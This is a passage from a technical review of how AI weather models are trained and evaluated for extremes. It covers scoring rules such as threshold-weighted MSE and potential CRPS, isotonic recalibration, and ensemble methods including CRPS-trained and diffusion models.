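Two years earlier, *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It too scored only the extremes that occurred, so the dilemma should have favoured HRES. Yet on the most extreme 5% of values worldwide in 2020, GraphCast beat HRES at most lead times for heat, cold and wind. Three days ahead, its RMSE on the hottest values was 1.32 K, against 1.50 K for HRES. Pangu-Weather was closer to HRES, and was worse than HRES for heat and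 wind at longer lead times.

Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of an extreme. Olivetti and Messori pooled all the values from a region and took the top 5%, without adjusting for place or season. The hottest 5% of all temperatures on Earth include many ordinary afternoons in hot countries. A forecast of the mean predicts those well because their temperatures are close to the expected value there. The comparison also used a 1.5° grid, which smooths local peaks, and scored all the models against ERA5, which the AI models had been trained on.

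The AI models' advantage shrank in places where heat is more unusual and at stricter thresholds. HRES's three-day forecasts for the hottest 5% in North America had an RMSE of 1.79 K, compared with 2.01 K for GraphCast. HRES also did better on the coldest 1% worldwide, though many of those values may come from Antarctica, where the AI models were weak. Olivetti and Messori also set a separate threshold for each grid point, but this left only 36 extreme values per point, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

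They also compared the range of forecast values with the range in ERA5, without matching individual days. HRES had the most realistic extremes overall. The AI models' hot and windy extremes were too weak, especially at long lead times, and their hottest forecasts for North America were about 2 K too low. The AI models did worse relative to HRES as lead time grew, which is consistent with averaging over possible outcomes but differs from what Zhang and colleagues found for records.

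### Three scores for the same forecasts

Zhang later worked with three statisticians on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares the scoring methods themselves. They compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, using 708 starting times in 2022, a year that none of the AI models had trained on, and lead times from one to ten days. They started all four models from the same set of analyses and scored the forecasts against that set. Records were again values beyond the ERA5 limits for 1979 to 2017, over land outside Antarctica.

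One of their scores, the outcome-weighted MSE, is the ordinary MSE over only the cases in which a record occurred. For a fixed threshold *t*, the best forecast under this score is E[*Y* | *Y* > *t*], the average outcome when *Y* exceeds the threshold, no matter how unlikely exceeding it is. In the town above, the best forecast is 40 °C every day.

The threshold-weighted MSE counts false alarms as well. Let *x* and *y* be the forecast and the outcome, measured from the record so that positive values are beyond it. The score is

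$$s(x,y)=\begin{cases}(x-y)^2 & \text{if both are beyond the record (hit)}\\ y^2 & \text{if only the outcome is (miss)}\\ x^2-2xy & \text{if only the forecast is (false alarm)}\\ 0 & \text{if neither is}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the forecast is 2 °C below the record and the outcome is 2 °C above it. The score for this miss is 2² = 4. If the forecast is 2 °C above the record and the outcome is 2 °C below it, the score is 2² + 2 × 2 × 2 = 12. Both forecasts are wrong by 4 °C, but the score penalizes the false alarm three times as heavily.

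The higher penalty keeps the mean as the best forecast. If the outcome is equally likely to be 2 °C above or below the record, the mean is at the record, and any forecast beyond it raises the expected score. A forecast beyond the record minimizes the expected score only when the mean is also beyond the record. Biegert and colleagues stress that the ratio of three is a mathematical property of the score and does not represent how much harm misses and false alarms do.

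In the town, the alarmist's threshold-weighted MSE is 34.2, and the skilled forecaster's is 0.2. But the forecaster who always predicts 30 °C also scores 0.2, because the score doesn't depend on how far below the record a forecast is, so recognising the ten risky days earns no credit.

On the 2022 records, the outcome-weighted MSE generally favoured HRES at all lead times, as in the first study. Under the threshold-weighted MSE, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally did best. A third score, which first converts each forecast into a recalibrated probability distribution, did not consistently favour HRES. Using a similar method, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) generally found the AI forecasts at least as informative about records in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*.

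Biegert and colleagues conclude that HRES's advantage on records appears to be specific to the outcome-weighted MSE. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because they did not repeat the precision and recall curves or the test that selected cases by forecast. HRES's advantage under the outcome-weighted MSE also depends on the region, since Aurora beat it on heat records at every lead time when they included the oceans and Antarctica.

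### Misses and false alarms

The scores disagree because the models make different kinds of error. The table combines all lead times. Its last column is calculated from the other figures that Biegert and colleagues report.

| Record | Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | False alarms per 100 actual records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 99 |
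| | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 18 |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 30 |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 11 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 43 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 4 |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 18 |
| | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 10 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 62 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 14 |
| | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 19 |
| | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 6 |

The AI models missed far more records than they falsely forecast. HRES missed fewer but raised many more false alarms, and it forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred. False alarms made up 65 to 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted MSE, while misses made up the largest part for the AI models, except in GraphCast's heat forecasts. HRES's share is so high partly because the score penalizes false alarms more heavily. By count, HRES missed slightly more cold records than it falsely forecast, and the two numbers were about equal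 for wind.

These counts also show how narrow Zhang and colleagues' second test was. HRES forecast about 2.5 times as many heat records as GraphCast in 2022, so at least 60% of HRES's record forecasts would have fallen outside such a test, even if all of GraphCast's had coincided with HRES's.

Averaging explains the shortage of record forecasts, but not all of the results in the table. If a model correctly forecasts the mean and that mean is beyond the record, the record should be broken at least about half the time, as long as the possible outcomes are roughly symmetric. Most of Pangu-Weather's and GraphCast's forecasts of wind records were false alarms, so these models had other errors too. HRES correctly forecast more wind records than either model, and a smaller share of its wind record forecasts were false alarms.

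Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted MSE into two parts. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate situations with different outcomes, and miscalibration measures how much the score would improve if each forecast were replaced by the average outcome that follows it. Discrimination was similar for all the models, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration, which rose steeply with lead time for HRES. The team notes that this measure of miscalibration is a demanding standard for a physics-based model, which is not meant to forecast the mean.

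The similar discrimination is evidence against a hard cap, which would give records and near-records the same forecast. It doesn't rule out a soft cap that pushes the highest forecasts closer together but keeps them in the right order, because recalibration would spread them out again.

These results come from one year and four models. The forecasts were scored against ECMWF's analyses, which probably favours HRES slightly. The confidence intervals treat errors at different places and times as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

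The better model for issuing warnings depends on how much harm a missed record does compared with a false alarm. Suppose a town warns its residents whenever a model forecasts a heat record. Based on the land figures, HRES would be a better choice than Aurora if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. For cold and wind records, the ratio is about 2. These ratios apply only if the town uses the forecasts without adjusting them. If it knows that Aurora understates extreme heat, it can issue a warning when the forecast is still a degree or two below the record.

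## How much information a muted forecast still holds

Issuing a warning when the forecast reaches a degree or two below the record works only if the model's forecasts are higher before record days than before other days. This property is called discrimination. It is separate from calibration, which is how well forecasts match the average outcomes that follow them. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too low is badly calibrated, but it discriminates perfectly between hot and cold days, and anyone who knows about the error can correct it. A thermometer stuck at 20 °C can't be corrected, even if 20 °C is right on average, because it reads the same on hot and cold days.

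A conditional-mean forecast is well calibrated as a mean, but it misleads people who compare it directly with a warning level.

### Acting below the warning level

Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, distinguish a target threshold from a decision threshold. The target threshold applies to the weather, such as 35 °C for a heat warning. The decision threshold is the forecast value at which the user acts, and it can be lower. Acting above a decision threshold makes sense if the chance of the event,

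$$\Pr(Y > t_Y \mid X = x),$$

never falls as the forecast *x* rises. Here *Y* is the outcome and *t*<sub>Y</sub> is the target threshold.

In the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.6, squared-error forecasts reach the level of the 1% event, 2.33 standard deviations above normal, only about twice in a century. If an operator instead acts on the highest 1% of forecasts, those above 1.40 standard deviations, there are about 365 warnings in a century, and the event follows about 18% of them. A forecast with the same correlation and realistic variability would do exactly as well with a threshold of 2.33. Scaling up a forecast's departures from normal, as Lam and colleagues did in their test of extreme heat, has the same effect as lowering the decision threshold.

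The right decision threshold depends on how predictable the weather is. At a correlation of 0.6, a forecast of 1.40 means a 12% chance of the event. At 0.9, which is more typical of a short-range forecast, the same forecast means a 1.6% chance. A forecast of moderate heat for next week can carry more risk than an identical forecast for tomorrow.

### From one number to a distribution

Isotonic distributional regression estimates these chances from past forecasts and outcomes. It doesn't assume a bell curve or any other shape, only that high outcomes never become less likely as the forecast rises. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2019) developed the general method, and *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) applied it to models that give a single number.

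In an invented example, a town has a warning level of 35 °C. The forecasts for six summer days, sorted from lowest to highest, were 26, 28, 29, 31, 32 and 33 °C, and the actual temperatures, in the same order, were 27, 33, 30, 38, 29 and 36 °C. The temperature passed the warning level on two of the days, but no forecast reached it.

The method starts with one temperature, say 35 °C, and marks each day 1 if the outcome was higher and 0 if it was not. Sorted from the lowest forecast to the highest, the marks are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The method treats each mark as a chance of exceeding 35 °C, and this chance must not fall as the forecast rises. Here it falls from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 31 to 32 °C, so the method pools those two days and gives both their average, ½. The chances become 0, 0, 0, ½, ½, 1 and no longer fall.

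At 37 °C the marks are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Pooling the fourth and fifth days gives each a chance of one half, but the sixth day still has a lower chance, so it joins the pool and all three days get one third. Repeating this for every temperature gives a full distribution for each forecast:

| Forecast (°C) | Outcome (°C) | Chance above 29 °C | Chance above 32 °C | Chance above 35 °C | Chance above 37 °C |
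|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 27 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 28 | 33 | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 29 | 30 | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 31 | 38 | 75% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 32 | 29 | 75% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 33 | 36 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |

A forecast of 31 °C now means a 50% chance of passing the warning level. Six days are far too few to make that figure reliable, and the 100% in the last row is based on a single day. Real applications use hundreds or thousands of pairs.

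For each temperature *z*, pooling solves a small least-squares problem:

$$\min_{p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(p_i - \mathbf{1}\{y_i > z\}\right)^2$$

Here *p* is the fitted chance for each day, *y* is the outcome, and the last term is the mark of 1 or 0. The CRPS adds up the same squared differences over all values of *z*, so this fit gives the lowest average CRPS under the rule. Henzi and colleagues prove that the fit is also best for versions of the CRPS that count only part of the range, such as temperatures above 35 °C.

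### A score that stretching cannot change

Gneiting and colleagues define the potential CRPS as the average CRPS of a model's forecasts after this correction, fitted to the same forecasts and outcomes being scored. For the six days, it is 1.10 °C. Ignoring the forecasts and giving all six outcomes equal chances every day would score 2.19 °C. The uncorrected forecasts are single numbers, so their CRPS is their average absolute error, 3.33 °C.

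Doubling each forecast's distance from 26 °C gives forecasts of 26, 30, 32, 36, 38 and 40 °C. Both hot days now have forecasts above the warning level, but the change also causes one false alarm and raises the average absolute error to 3.50 °C. The potential CRPS is still 1.10 °C because the order of the days is the same, which leaves the marks, the pools and the fitted chances unchanged. Any change that keeps the forecasts in the same order has no effect on the potential CRPS, which is zero only if the outcomes never fall as the forecasts rise.

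The four forecasters who shared one weather state but reported different functionals therefore have the same potential CRPS, which Gneiting and colleagues found to be 3.52.

The correction undoes shrinking, but it can't remove noise. In the Gaussian model, if the mean of a predictive distribution has a correlation of 0.9 with the weather, its potential CRPS is about 0.25, while that of a single random draw from the same distribution is about 0.33, even though both reflect the same knowledge. A physics-based run resembles a draw more than a mean, so the potential CRPS still gives some advantage to models trained on squared error. This score measures how much a user can learn from one number, which may be less than they could learn from an ensemble produced by the same model.

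### GraphCast against HRES

Gneiting and colleagues applied the score to WeatherBench 2, a public archive of forecasts and matching weather data. They compared 2020 forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES for sea-level pressure, near-surface temperature and near-surface wind, at five lead times from one to ten days. All three models started from ECMWF's operational analyses and were scored against them. GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS in all 15 combinations of variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind, but HRES beat it on temperature.

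This version of GraphCast had an advantage because its fine-tuning data included 2020. The team also tested versions of the AI models trained on and started from ERA5. GraphCast again did better than HRES on pressure and wind, whether ERA5 or the operational analyses were used as the truth. For temperature, the ranking against HRES depended on which truth was used and on lead time, and at many grid points the difference was not statistically significant.

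This result is compatible with Brenowitz and colleagues' finding that the same three models nearly tied as lagged ensembles. Averaging an ensemble can correct a storm's position, but the isotonic correction cannot, because it adjusts only one number at one grid point.

### How close the potential is to a real ensemble

The potential CRPS is fitted to its own test data, so it could be too optimistic to be informative. Gneiting and colleagues checked it by comparing the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble at each grid point. The two were very close, though the potential CRPS was somewhat too optimistic at one day and too pessimistic at seven and ten days. The team had expected this pattern because fitting to the test data improves HRES's score, but a real ensemble has information about the coming weather that a single run lacks, and this matters more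 at longer lead times.

The correlations between the two scores were close to 1, partly because both scores are larger wherever the weather varies more. The similar size of the scores is stronger evidence than the correlations.

Walz and colleagues had already tested the correction on new forecasts, which is closer to what an operator would do. For temperature about 1.5 km up, they fitted it to HRES forecasts from 2010 to 2016 and scored it on 2017 and 2018. For daily rain at Frankfurt airport, they fitted it to 2007 to 2014 and scored it on 2015 and 2016. The average CRPS was:

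| Forecast | HRES alone | HRES corrected | ECMWF ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 3 days ahead (K) | 0.998 | 0.736 | **0.696** |
| Temperature, 5 days ahead (K) | 1.543 | 1.122 | **0.998** |
| Frankfurt rain, 1 day ahead (mm) | 1.125 | **0.732** | 0.752 |
| Frankfurt rain, 5 days ahead (mm) | 1.686 | 1.001 | **0.981** |

The correction achieved most of the ensemble's improvement over a single run with hardly any extra computing, whereas an ensemble takes 10 to 15 times as much computing as one run. It did better than the ensemble on next-day rain largely because it had learned from the airport's own rain gauge, while the ensemble's values described a whole grid cell. However, these scores mostly reflect ordinary weather, because rare extremes contribute little to them.

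### The same test for extremes

In their June 2026 study, *Towards Fair Comparisons*, Biegert and colleagues restricted the potential CRPS to extremes with a threshold-weighted version, which adds up the squared differences only beyond a chosen threshold. In the six-day example, with a threshold of 35 °C, this score is 0.31 °C, compared with 0.50 °C for a forecast that is the same every day. Days without extremes still count, because any probability the fit gives to an extreme worsens the score when none occurs. Exaggerating every forecast does not improve the score, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

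A comparison of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES used 702 starting times in 2020 at 29,040 grid points, or about 20 million pairs of forecast and outcome for each variable and lead time. The monthly records it examined were for high and low pressure, high and low temperature, strong wind and heavy rain. GraphCast beat HRES on all six at each of the five lead times. FuXi also did well, and the ranking of the models changed little between ordinary weather and extremes.

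Consider how the score treats a place with exactly one record during the year, a record that beat the old one by a margin *m*. If the record day had the *k*th highest forecast relative to the old record, the fit gives the top *k* days a chance of 1/*k* each. The scores for the year then add up to

$$m\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

A model gets a perfect score of zero if it gave its highest forecast for the record day, even if that forecast was far below the record. The score rises to half of *m* if one other day had a higher forecast and to 90% of *m* if nine did, so it depends heavily on whether the record day ranked at or very near the top.

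About a third of grid points had at least one heat record in 2020, and only 7% had a cold record. Grid points with records averaged between one and three of each kind. At grid points without records, all the models score zero because the fit assigns zero probability to a value that never occurred.

GraphCast's lead is consistent on average but hard to establish in any one place. Biegert and colleagues tested whether differences between the models were significant for values above the 99th percentile. In 93.5% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, no model was significantly better than all the others. In another 3.4%, every available AI model significantly beat HRES, mostly for rain and temperature one day ahead.

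The grid may also matter. Like Olivetti and Messori, the team used a 1.5° grid, which smooths local peaks. Biegert and colleagues later compared forecasts of 2022 records on a 0.25° grid over land, and HRES had the best threshold-weighted potential CRPS at short lead times. At longer lead times, GraphCast and Aurora did better on cold records, and the models' scores on wind converged. That study also used a different year, set of models and reference data, so the finer grid is only one possible reason for the difference. In both studies, the AI models' forecasts carried much more information about records than their raw values suggested. The claim that they carry more than HRES forecasts is less well supported, especially a day or so ahead.

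### What the correction loses on new data

The potential CRPS is the best score the correction could reach, because the fit uses outcomes a live forecaster could not know. To test how close a live forecast could come to that score, Biegert and colleagues fitted the correction to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, using Pangu-Weather and HRES, the only models with forecasts for all three years. For the highest and lowest 1% of values, the ranking of the two models mostly held, with Pangu-Weather generally ahead. But both models' scores worsened by more than the difference between them. For extreme pressure one day ahead, the new scores were about six times the potential ones.

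The gap generally widened for more extreme thresholds, especially at short lead times. The method fails completely for records, because the fitted distributions contain only values that occurred in the training period and so give zero probability to any value beyond that range. Each model's score is then the margin by which the record was broken, which is the same for every model. The result that GraphCast beats HRES on records therefore concerns information that this correction can reveal only after the record has been set.

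Smoothing the distributions would give new values some probability. Walz and colleagues spread each past outcome into a small curve, but the probability of a record then depends on the tail shape they choose for the curve. Without smoothing, the probabilities are somewhat crude even within the range of past weather. Biegert, Resin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* that for new outcomes the fitted probabilities cluster at simple fractions such as ½ and ⅓, because each one is the average of a small pool of zeros and ones. Smoothing removed the clusters but introduced other calibration errors, and barely changed the CRPS.

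### Reading the raw number

An operator who sees only a forecast of 33 °C, with a warning level of 35 °C, has no reason to act. To use the forecast, the operator needs a record of what temperatures followed similar forecasts from the same model at the same place and lead time. That record can become a worse guide each time the model changes, and HRES has typically changed once or twice a year. With a suitable record, the operator can look up the chance of passing 35 °C and decide whether it is high enough to justify a warning.

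That chance is an average over all the situations that produced the same number. In the one-in-twenty flood example, the forecast was 19.5 mm, but the same model might also forecast 19.5 mm when steady rain of about that amount is nearly certain. If the two situations are equally common, a flood follows one in forty such forecasts. That rate is correct on average, but it is half the true risk on one kind of day and far too high on the other. Squared-error training did not reward the network for reporting the difference, and no correction based on the number alone can recover it. Forecasts for neighbouring places or other variables might help tell such days apart.

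The operator has the least evidence when a forecast is higher than any in the record. The basic correction then gives the same distribution as it does for the highest earlier forecast, even though the new forecast may be the clearest warning the model can produce.

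## Models that produce many possible outcomes

A single forecast of 19.5 mm can mean steady rain or a 1-in-20 chance of a flood. An ensemble distinguishes the two, because every member predicts about 19.5 mm in the first case, while in the second roughly 19 members in 20 predict 10 mm and the rest predict 200 mm.

To draw such members, a network needs random numbers as an input along with the current weather, and a training objective that rewards using them. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean whatever the random numbers are, so the network learns to ignore them. Developers usually avoid this either by scoring a small ensemble directly with the CRPS or by training a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a weather map step by step.

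### Rewarding spread as well as accuracy

The CRPS can be written as a sum of squared differences over all values, as in the six-day example. *FourCastNet 3* also gives an equivalent form that is easier to use in training:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathrm{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}|X-X'|$$

Here *F* is the predictive distribution, *y* is the outcome, and *X* and *X*′ are two members drawn independently from *F*. The first term is the average distance from a member to the outcome, so it rewards accuracy. Subtracting the second term, which is half the average distance between two members, rewards spread. A single-number forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

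For the town with a 95% chance of 10 mm and a 5% chance of 200 mm, the scores are:

| Forecast | Score if 10 mm falls | Score if 200 mm falls | Expected score (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.5 | 171.5 | **9.03** |
| 10 mm only | 0 | 190 | 9.5 |
| 19.5 mm only | 9.5 | 180.5 | 18.05 |

The first term is 18.05 mm for the true distribution, because some members predict floods on dry days and most predict dry weather on flood days. A network trained on that term alone would predict 10 mm in every member, which lowers the term to 9.5 mm. The second term takes 9.03 mm off the true distribution's score, just enough to make it the best. The factor of one half is needed because subtracting the full distance would reward so much spread that the best forecast would give the flood a 27.5% chance.

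The mean, which was the best forecast under squared error, now scores worst of the three. But the true distribution scores only about 5% better than a forecast that leaves the flood out. For a flood with a 1% chance, the difference would be about 1%, so the CRPS only weakly penalizes a network for failing to learn rare outcomes.

### Scoring two members at a time

During training, developers must estimate both terms from a few members, because each extra member requires another run of the network. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe the model behind ECMWF's AI ensemble in *AIFS-CRPS*. They trained a coarse version with four members and the 0.25° version with two.

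The obvious estimate of the spread averages the distance over all pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Those self-pairs have a distance of zero, so they lower the estimate, and the loss rewards spread too little. With two members, self-pairs make up half of all pairs, and the estimate is half what it should be. In the flood example, a network trained on this version of the score with ten members or fewer would do best by never forecasting the flood. With 16 members, it would give the flood a 2% chance instead of 5%.

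The fair CRPS leaves out the self-pairs:

$$\mathrm{fCRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y| - \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

Here *M* is the number of members. On average, this version gives the right answer for any ensemble of two or more. But if one of two members exactly matches the outcome, the two terms cancel and the score is zero whatever the other member predicts, so that other member can drift to absurd values without penalty. Exact matches become more likely when the computer stores numbers with few digits, which developers do to save time and memory.

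Lang and colleagues therefore train on an "almost fair" mixture, 95% fair and 5% ordinary. This stops the drift, but the ordinary part brings back some of the bias against spread. With two members, the expected loss is lowest when the forecast gives the flood a 3.8% chance. The best forecast under this loss contains nothing above the level that the real outcome exceeds 1.25% of the time, and the low end is cut off in the same way. With four members, the cutoff is at about 0.6%. Successive six-hour steps can still combine into rarer outcomes, so the effect on a ten-day forecast is probably smaller. The cutoff is still a built-in reason for an ensemble to understate the rarest events, and it is unrelated to averaging.

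NVIDIA's developers found that the fair CRPS occasionally made early training of FourCastNet 3 unstable, so they began with the ordinary CRPS and 16 ensemble members, then switched to the fair CRPS with two members and finally four.

### Where the randomness enters

AIFS-CRPS adds randomness through layer normalisation, a step repeated throughout a network that rescales the internal values to a standard range and then applies a learned scale and offset. In AIFS-CRPS, a small extra network generates the scale and offset from random noise, so the same starting weather produces a different forecast each time. Every ensemble member gets fresh noise at every six-hour step, so none is equivalent to the unaltered control member in a physics-based ensemble.

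Each point of the model's internal grid has its own noise, and the 0.25° version has about 40,000 points. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 system is built on FGN (functional generative network), which instead uses a single set of 32 random numbers for the whole globe at each step (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). Those 32 numbers account for all the random variation in an output of 87 million values.

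FGN also allows for uncertainty about the network itself. Its developers trained four copies from different random initial parameters and took 14 members from each, for an ensemble of 56. The four copies should disagree where the archive has too few examples to determine the right forecast.

FourCastNet 3's noise consists of random patterns on the sphere, with a range of sizes, which change gradually from one step to the next.

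### Good scores for impossible maps

All these models apply the CRPS to one grid point and one variable at a time and then average the scores. *FourCastNet 3* explains the weakness of this with a thought experiment that shuffles a perfect ensemble's values among its members, separately at each grid point. Every point still has the same set of values, so the score doesn't change, but each map is now a patchwork of different forecasts.

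If a storm is certain to hit exactly one of two cells, A or B, a realistic ensemble puts it in A in half its members and in B in the other half. After the members' values are shuffled independently in each cell, a quarter of the members have a storm in both cells and a quarter have none. Both ensembles have a total CRPS of 0.5. A resident of A can rely on either ensemble, but the shuffled one would mislead someone managing a river that drains both cells, because it gives a 25% chance of double the rain and a 25% chance of no rain, when neither can happen.

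FGN's forecasts mostly avoid this, although nothing in its loss requires it to. To check, Alet and colleagues scored its forecasts of averages and maximums over circular areas from 120 km to about 3,800 km across. These values depend on how neighbouring points vary together. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% lower for the averages and 7.5% lower for the maximums than that of GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, which learns whole maps instead of separate points. FGN has about three times as many parameters per copy as GenCast, but a version with one smaller network and no multi-step training still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

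The 32 random numbers can't adjust millions of points independently. Alet and colleagues speculate that the easiest way for the network to get the spread right everywhere may therefore be for each number to control a coherent change in the weather, such as moving a storm west. Thirty-two numbers may be slightly too few. Some humidity forecasts contain a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suggest that a few more random numbers might remove it.

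### Adding a score for each wave

FourCastNet 3's loss has a second term, which splits each map into waves, as in the analysis of smoothing, and computes the CRPS of every wave's coefficient. With only two cells, the waves are the total of A and B and the difference between them. The realistic ensemble always gets the total right and scores 0.5 over both waves. The shuffled ensemble scores 0.75, so the loss now penalizes shuffling.

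NeuralGCM's forecasts blur. Its loss also had a wave term, but its developers filtered out the finest waves because they are hard to predict. FourCastNet 3's developers kept all the wavelengths, reasoning that the CRPS already allows for unpredictability. In FourCastNet 3's 15-day forecasts from 2020, the power at every scale stayed within about 20% of ERA5's. The wave term scores each wave separately, so a model could in principle still combine the waves in unrealistic ways.

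The Norwegian Meteorological Institute's regional model Bris gives a more direct comparison of losses. It has a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries and a 31 km grid elsewhere. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, compared three versions with MEPS, the physics-based ensemble that Nordic forecasters use:

| Training loss | Rain 18 hours ahead on 8 June 2025 | Fine detail compared with MEPS |
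|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Showers blur into widespread light rain | Too little at most scales |
| CRPS at each grid point | Local showers, with heavy speckle | Far too much below about 10 km |
| CRPS at each grid point and for each wave | Distinct, mostly coherent showers | Close, with a slight loss by 60 hours |

The squared-error version came from earlier work, and the version without the wave term skipped the last stage of training, so the loss was not the only difference. Still, the two CRPS versions failed in the way we would expect from the shuffling argument. The one scored only at separate points had plenty of variation, but it was poorly arranged. Bris, like AIFS-CRPS, takes its noise at each point of the internal grid, and its finer grid allows more speckle.

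AIFS-CRPS had a milder form of the problem. In early versions, the pressure contours in long forecasts became wiggly. Lang and colleagues traced this to the network predicting a change and adding it to the previous map. To move a storm, the change has to cancel the storm exactly at its old position, and small errors leave traces that build up over many steps. They fixed this by smoothing the previous map to a grid of about 300 km before adding the change, so the network had to generate the fine detail at every step. The members then maintained realistic variation throughout the forecast, whereas ECMWF's squared-error model kept losing detail.

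Training over several steps made squared-error forecasts smoother. The CRPS doesn't encourage this smoothing, because it rewards forecasts that represent the full range of outcomes at every lead time. AIFS-CRPS was trained on up to 12 steps, and its forecasts showed no visible blurring.

### Turning noise into weather

Diffusion models came from image generation. GenCast is a diffusion model that forecasts the weather in 12-hour steps. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was the first AI weather model to clearly beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at high resolution.

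For training, the developers take a date from the archive, look up what the weather did over the next 12 hours, and add random noise to it:

$$z = x + \sigma\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the true change in the weather, *ε* is random noise and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. *σ* ranges from values so small that *x* is nearly unchanged to values so large that only noise is visible. The network receives *z*, *σ* and the two most recent weather maps, and has to estimate *x*.

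To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise at the highest strength and asks the network for its estimate, *D*. It doesn't accept that estimate as the forecast. It moves part of the way towards it, to a slightly lower noise level:

$$z_{\text{next}} = D + \frac{\sigma_{\text{next}}}{\sigma}\,(z - D)$$

The distance between *z* and the estimate shrinks in proportion to the noise. The network then makes a new estimate from the cleaner input, and this repeats until no noise is left. The result is one possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead. Feeding that state back into the network produces a forecast for the next 12 hours, and starting again with different noise produces another ensemble member.

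GenCast takes 20 of these noise-removing steps for each 12 hours of weather. It uses a more accurate version of the formula, which runs the network twice in every step except the last, or 39 times in all. It also adds a little fresh noise along the way.

### Why the squared error doesn't blur the result

The denoising network's loss is squared error, and Price and colleagues say they train it to predict an expectation, the average of all the clean states that fit the noisy input. GenCast's forecasts are sharp even though this looks like the same objective that made GraphCast's forecasts smooth.

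GraphCast's only input is the current weather, so it has to average over everything that could follow. The denoising network also receives a noisy version of one particular outcome. When the noise is strong, this extra input adds almost no information, and the network's estimate is close to the ordinary mean. As the noise weakens, fewer outcomes fit the input, so the network averages over fewer of them, until only one is left and the estimate matches it.

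The flood example is simple enough to calculate exactly. The table shows how two forecasts develop under the formula above, using very small steps. One starts from random noise in the middle of the possible range, and the other from noise near the top, at the 98th percentile.

| Noise strength (mm) | Middle start: noisy value | Network's estimate | High start: noisy value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
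| 1,000 | 19 | 19.4 | 2,075 | 23.5 |
| 300 | 19 | 18.0 | 643 | 37 |
| 100 | 16 | 11.8 | 259 | 104 |
| 30 | 12 | 10.0 | 208 | 200 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 200 | 200 |

Both begin with an estimate near 19.5 mm, the squared-error forecast. Stopping there would give the blurred answer. Moving only part of the way keeps some of the original noise, which shifts the next estimate slightly towards one outcome. The shift grows with each step. By the end, the highest 5% of random starts have become floods and the other 95% have become 10 mm of rain, so the members have the right proportions even though each step estimates only a mean.

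Price and colleagues show the same thing on real weather maps of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. One day ahead, GenCast's members were sharp and nearly alike. Fifteen days ahead, they were just as sharp but showed different weather, and only their average was blurred. A user who wants the forecast that minimizes squared error can still get it by averaging the members.

### Some smoothing remains

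NOAA's HRRRCast comes close to a controlled test of deterministic against diffusion models. It imitates HRRR, a physics-based model that covers the contiguous United States in enough detail to show individual thunderstorms. In *HRRRCast*, Abdi, Jankov and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network as a deterministic model and as a diffusion model, using squared error as the loss both times.

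The deterministic version lost fine detail in its radar maps within an hour, while the diffusion version was still much closer to the real pattern at six hours. Most of the blurring therefore came from requiring a single forecast, not from squaring the errors.

But HRRRCast's forecasts still become somewhat smooth at longer lead times, and they contained only about 40 to 80% as many storm grid points as occurred. The physics-based HRRR, by contrast, produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many as occurred. A perfectly trained diffusion model would produce storms as often as they happen, so the shortage probably has a cause other than the form of the loss. Abdi and colleagues suggest that errors in the training analyses, which sometimes lack storms or misplace them, make intense storms harder to learn. HRRRCast was also trained on only three years of data and used a 6 km grid, twice as coarse as HRRR's.

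The deterministic version had a lower RMSE than the average of ten diffusion members for most variables. Some of that gap is expected, because ten members give only a rough estimate of the mean. Even with a perfect ensemble, the average of ten members has an RMSE about 5% above that of the true mean.

### Ensembles from a deterministic model

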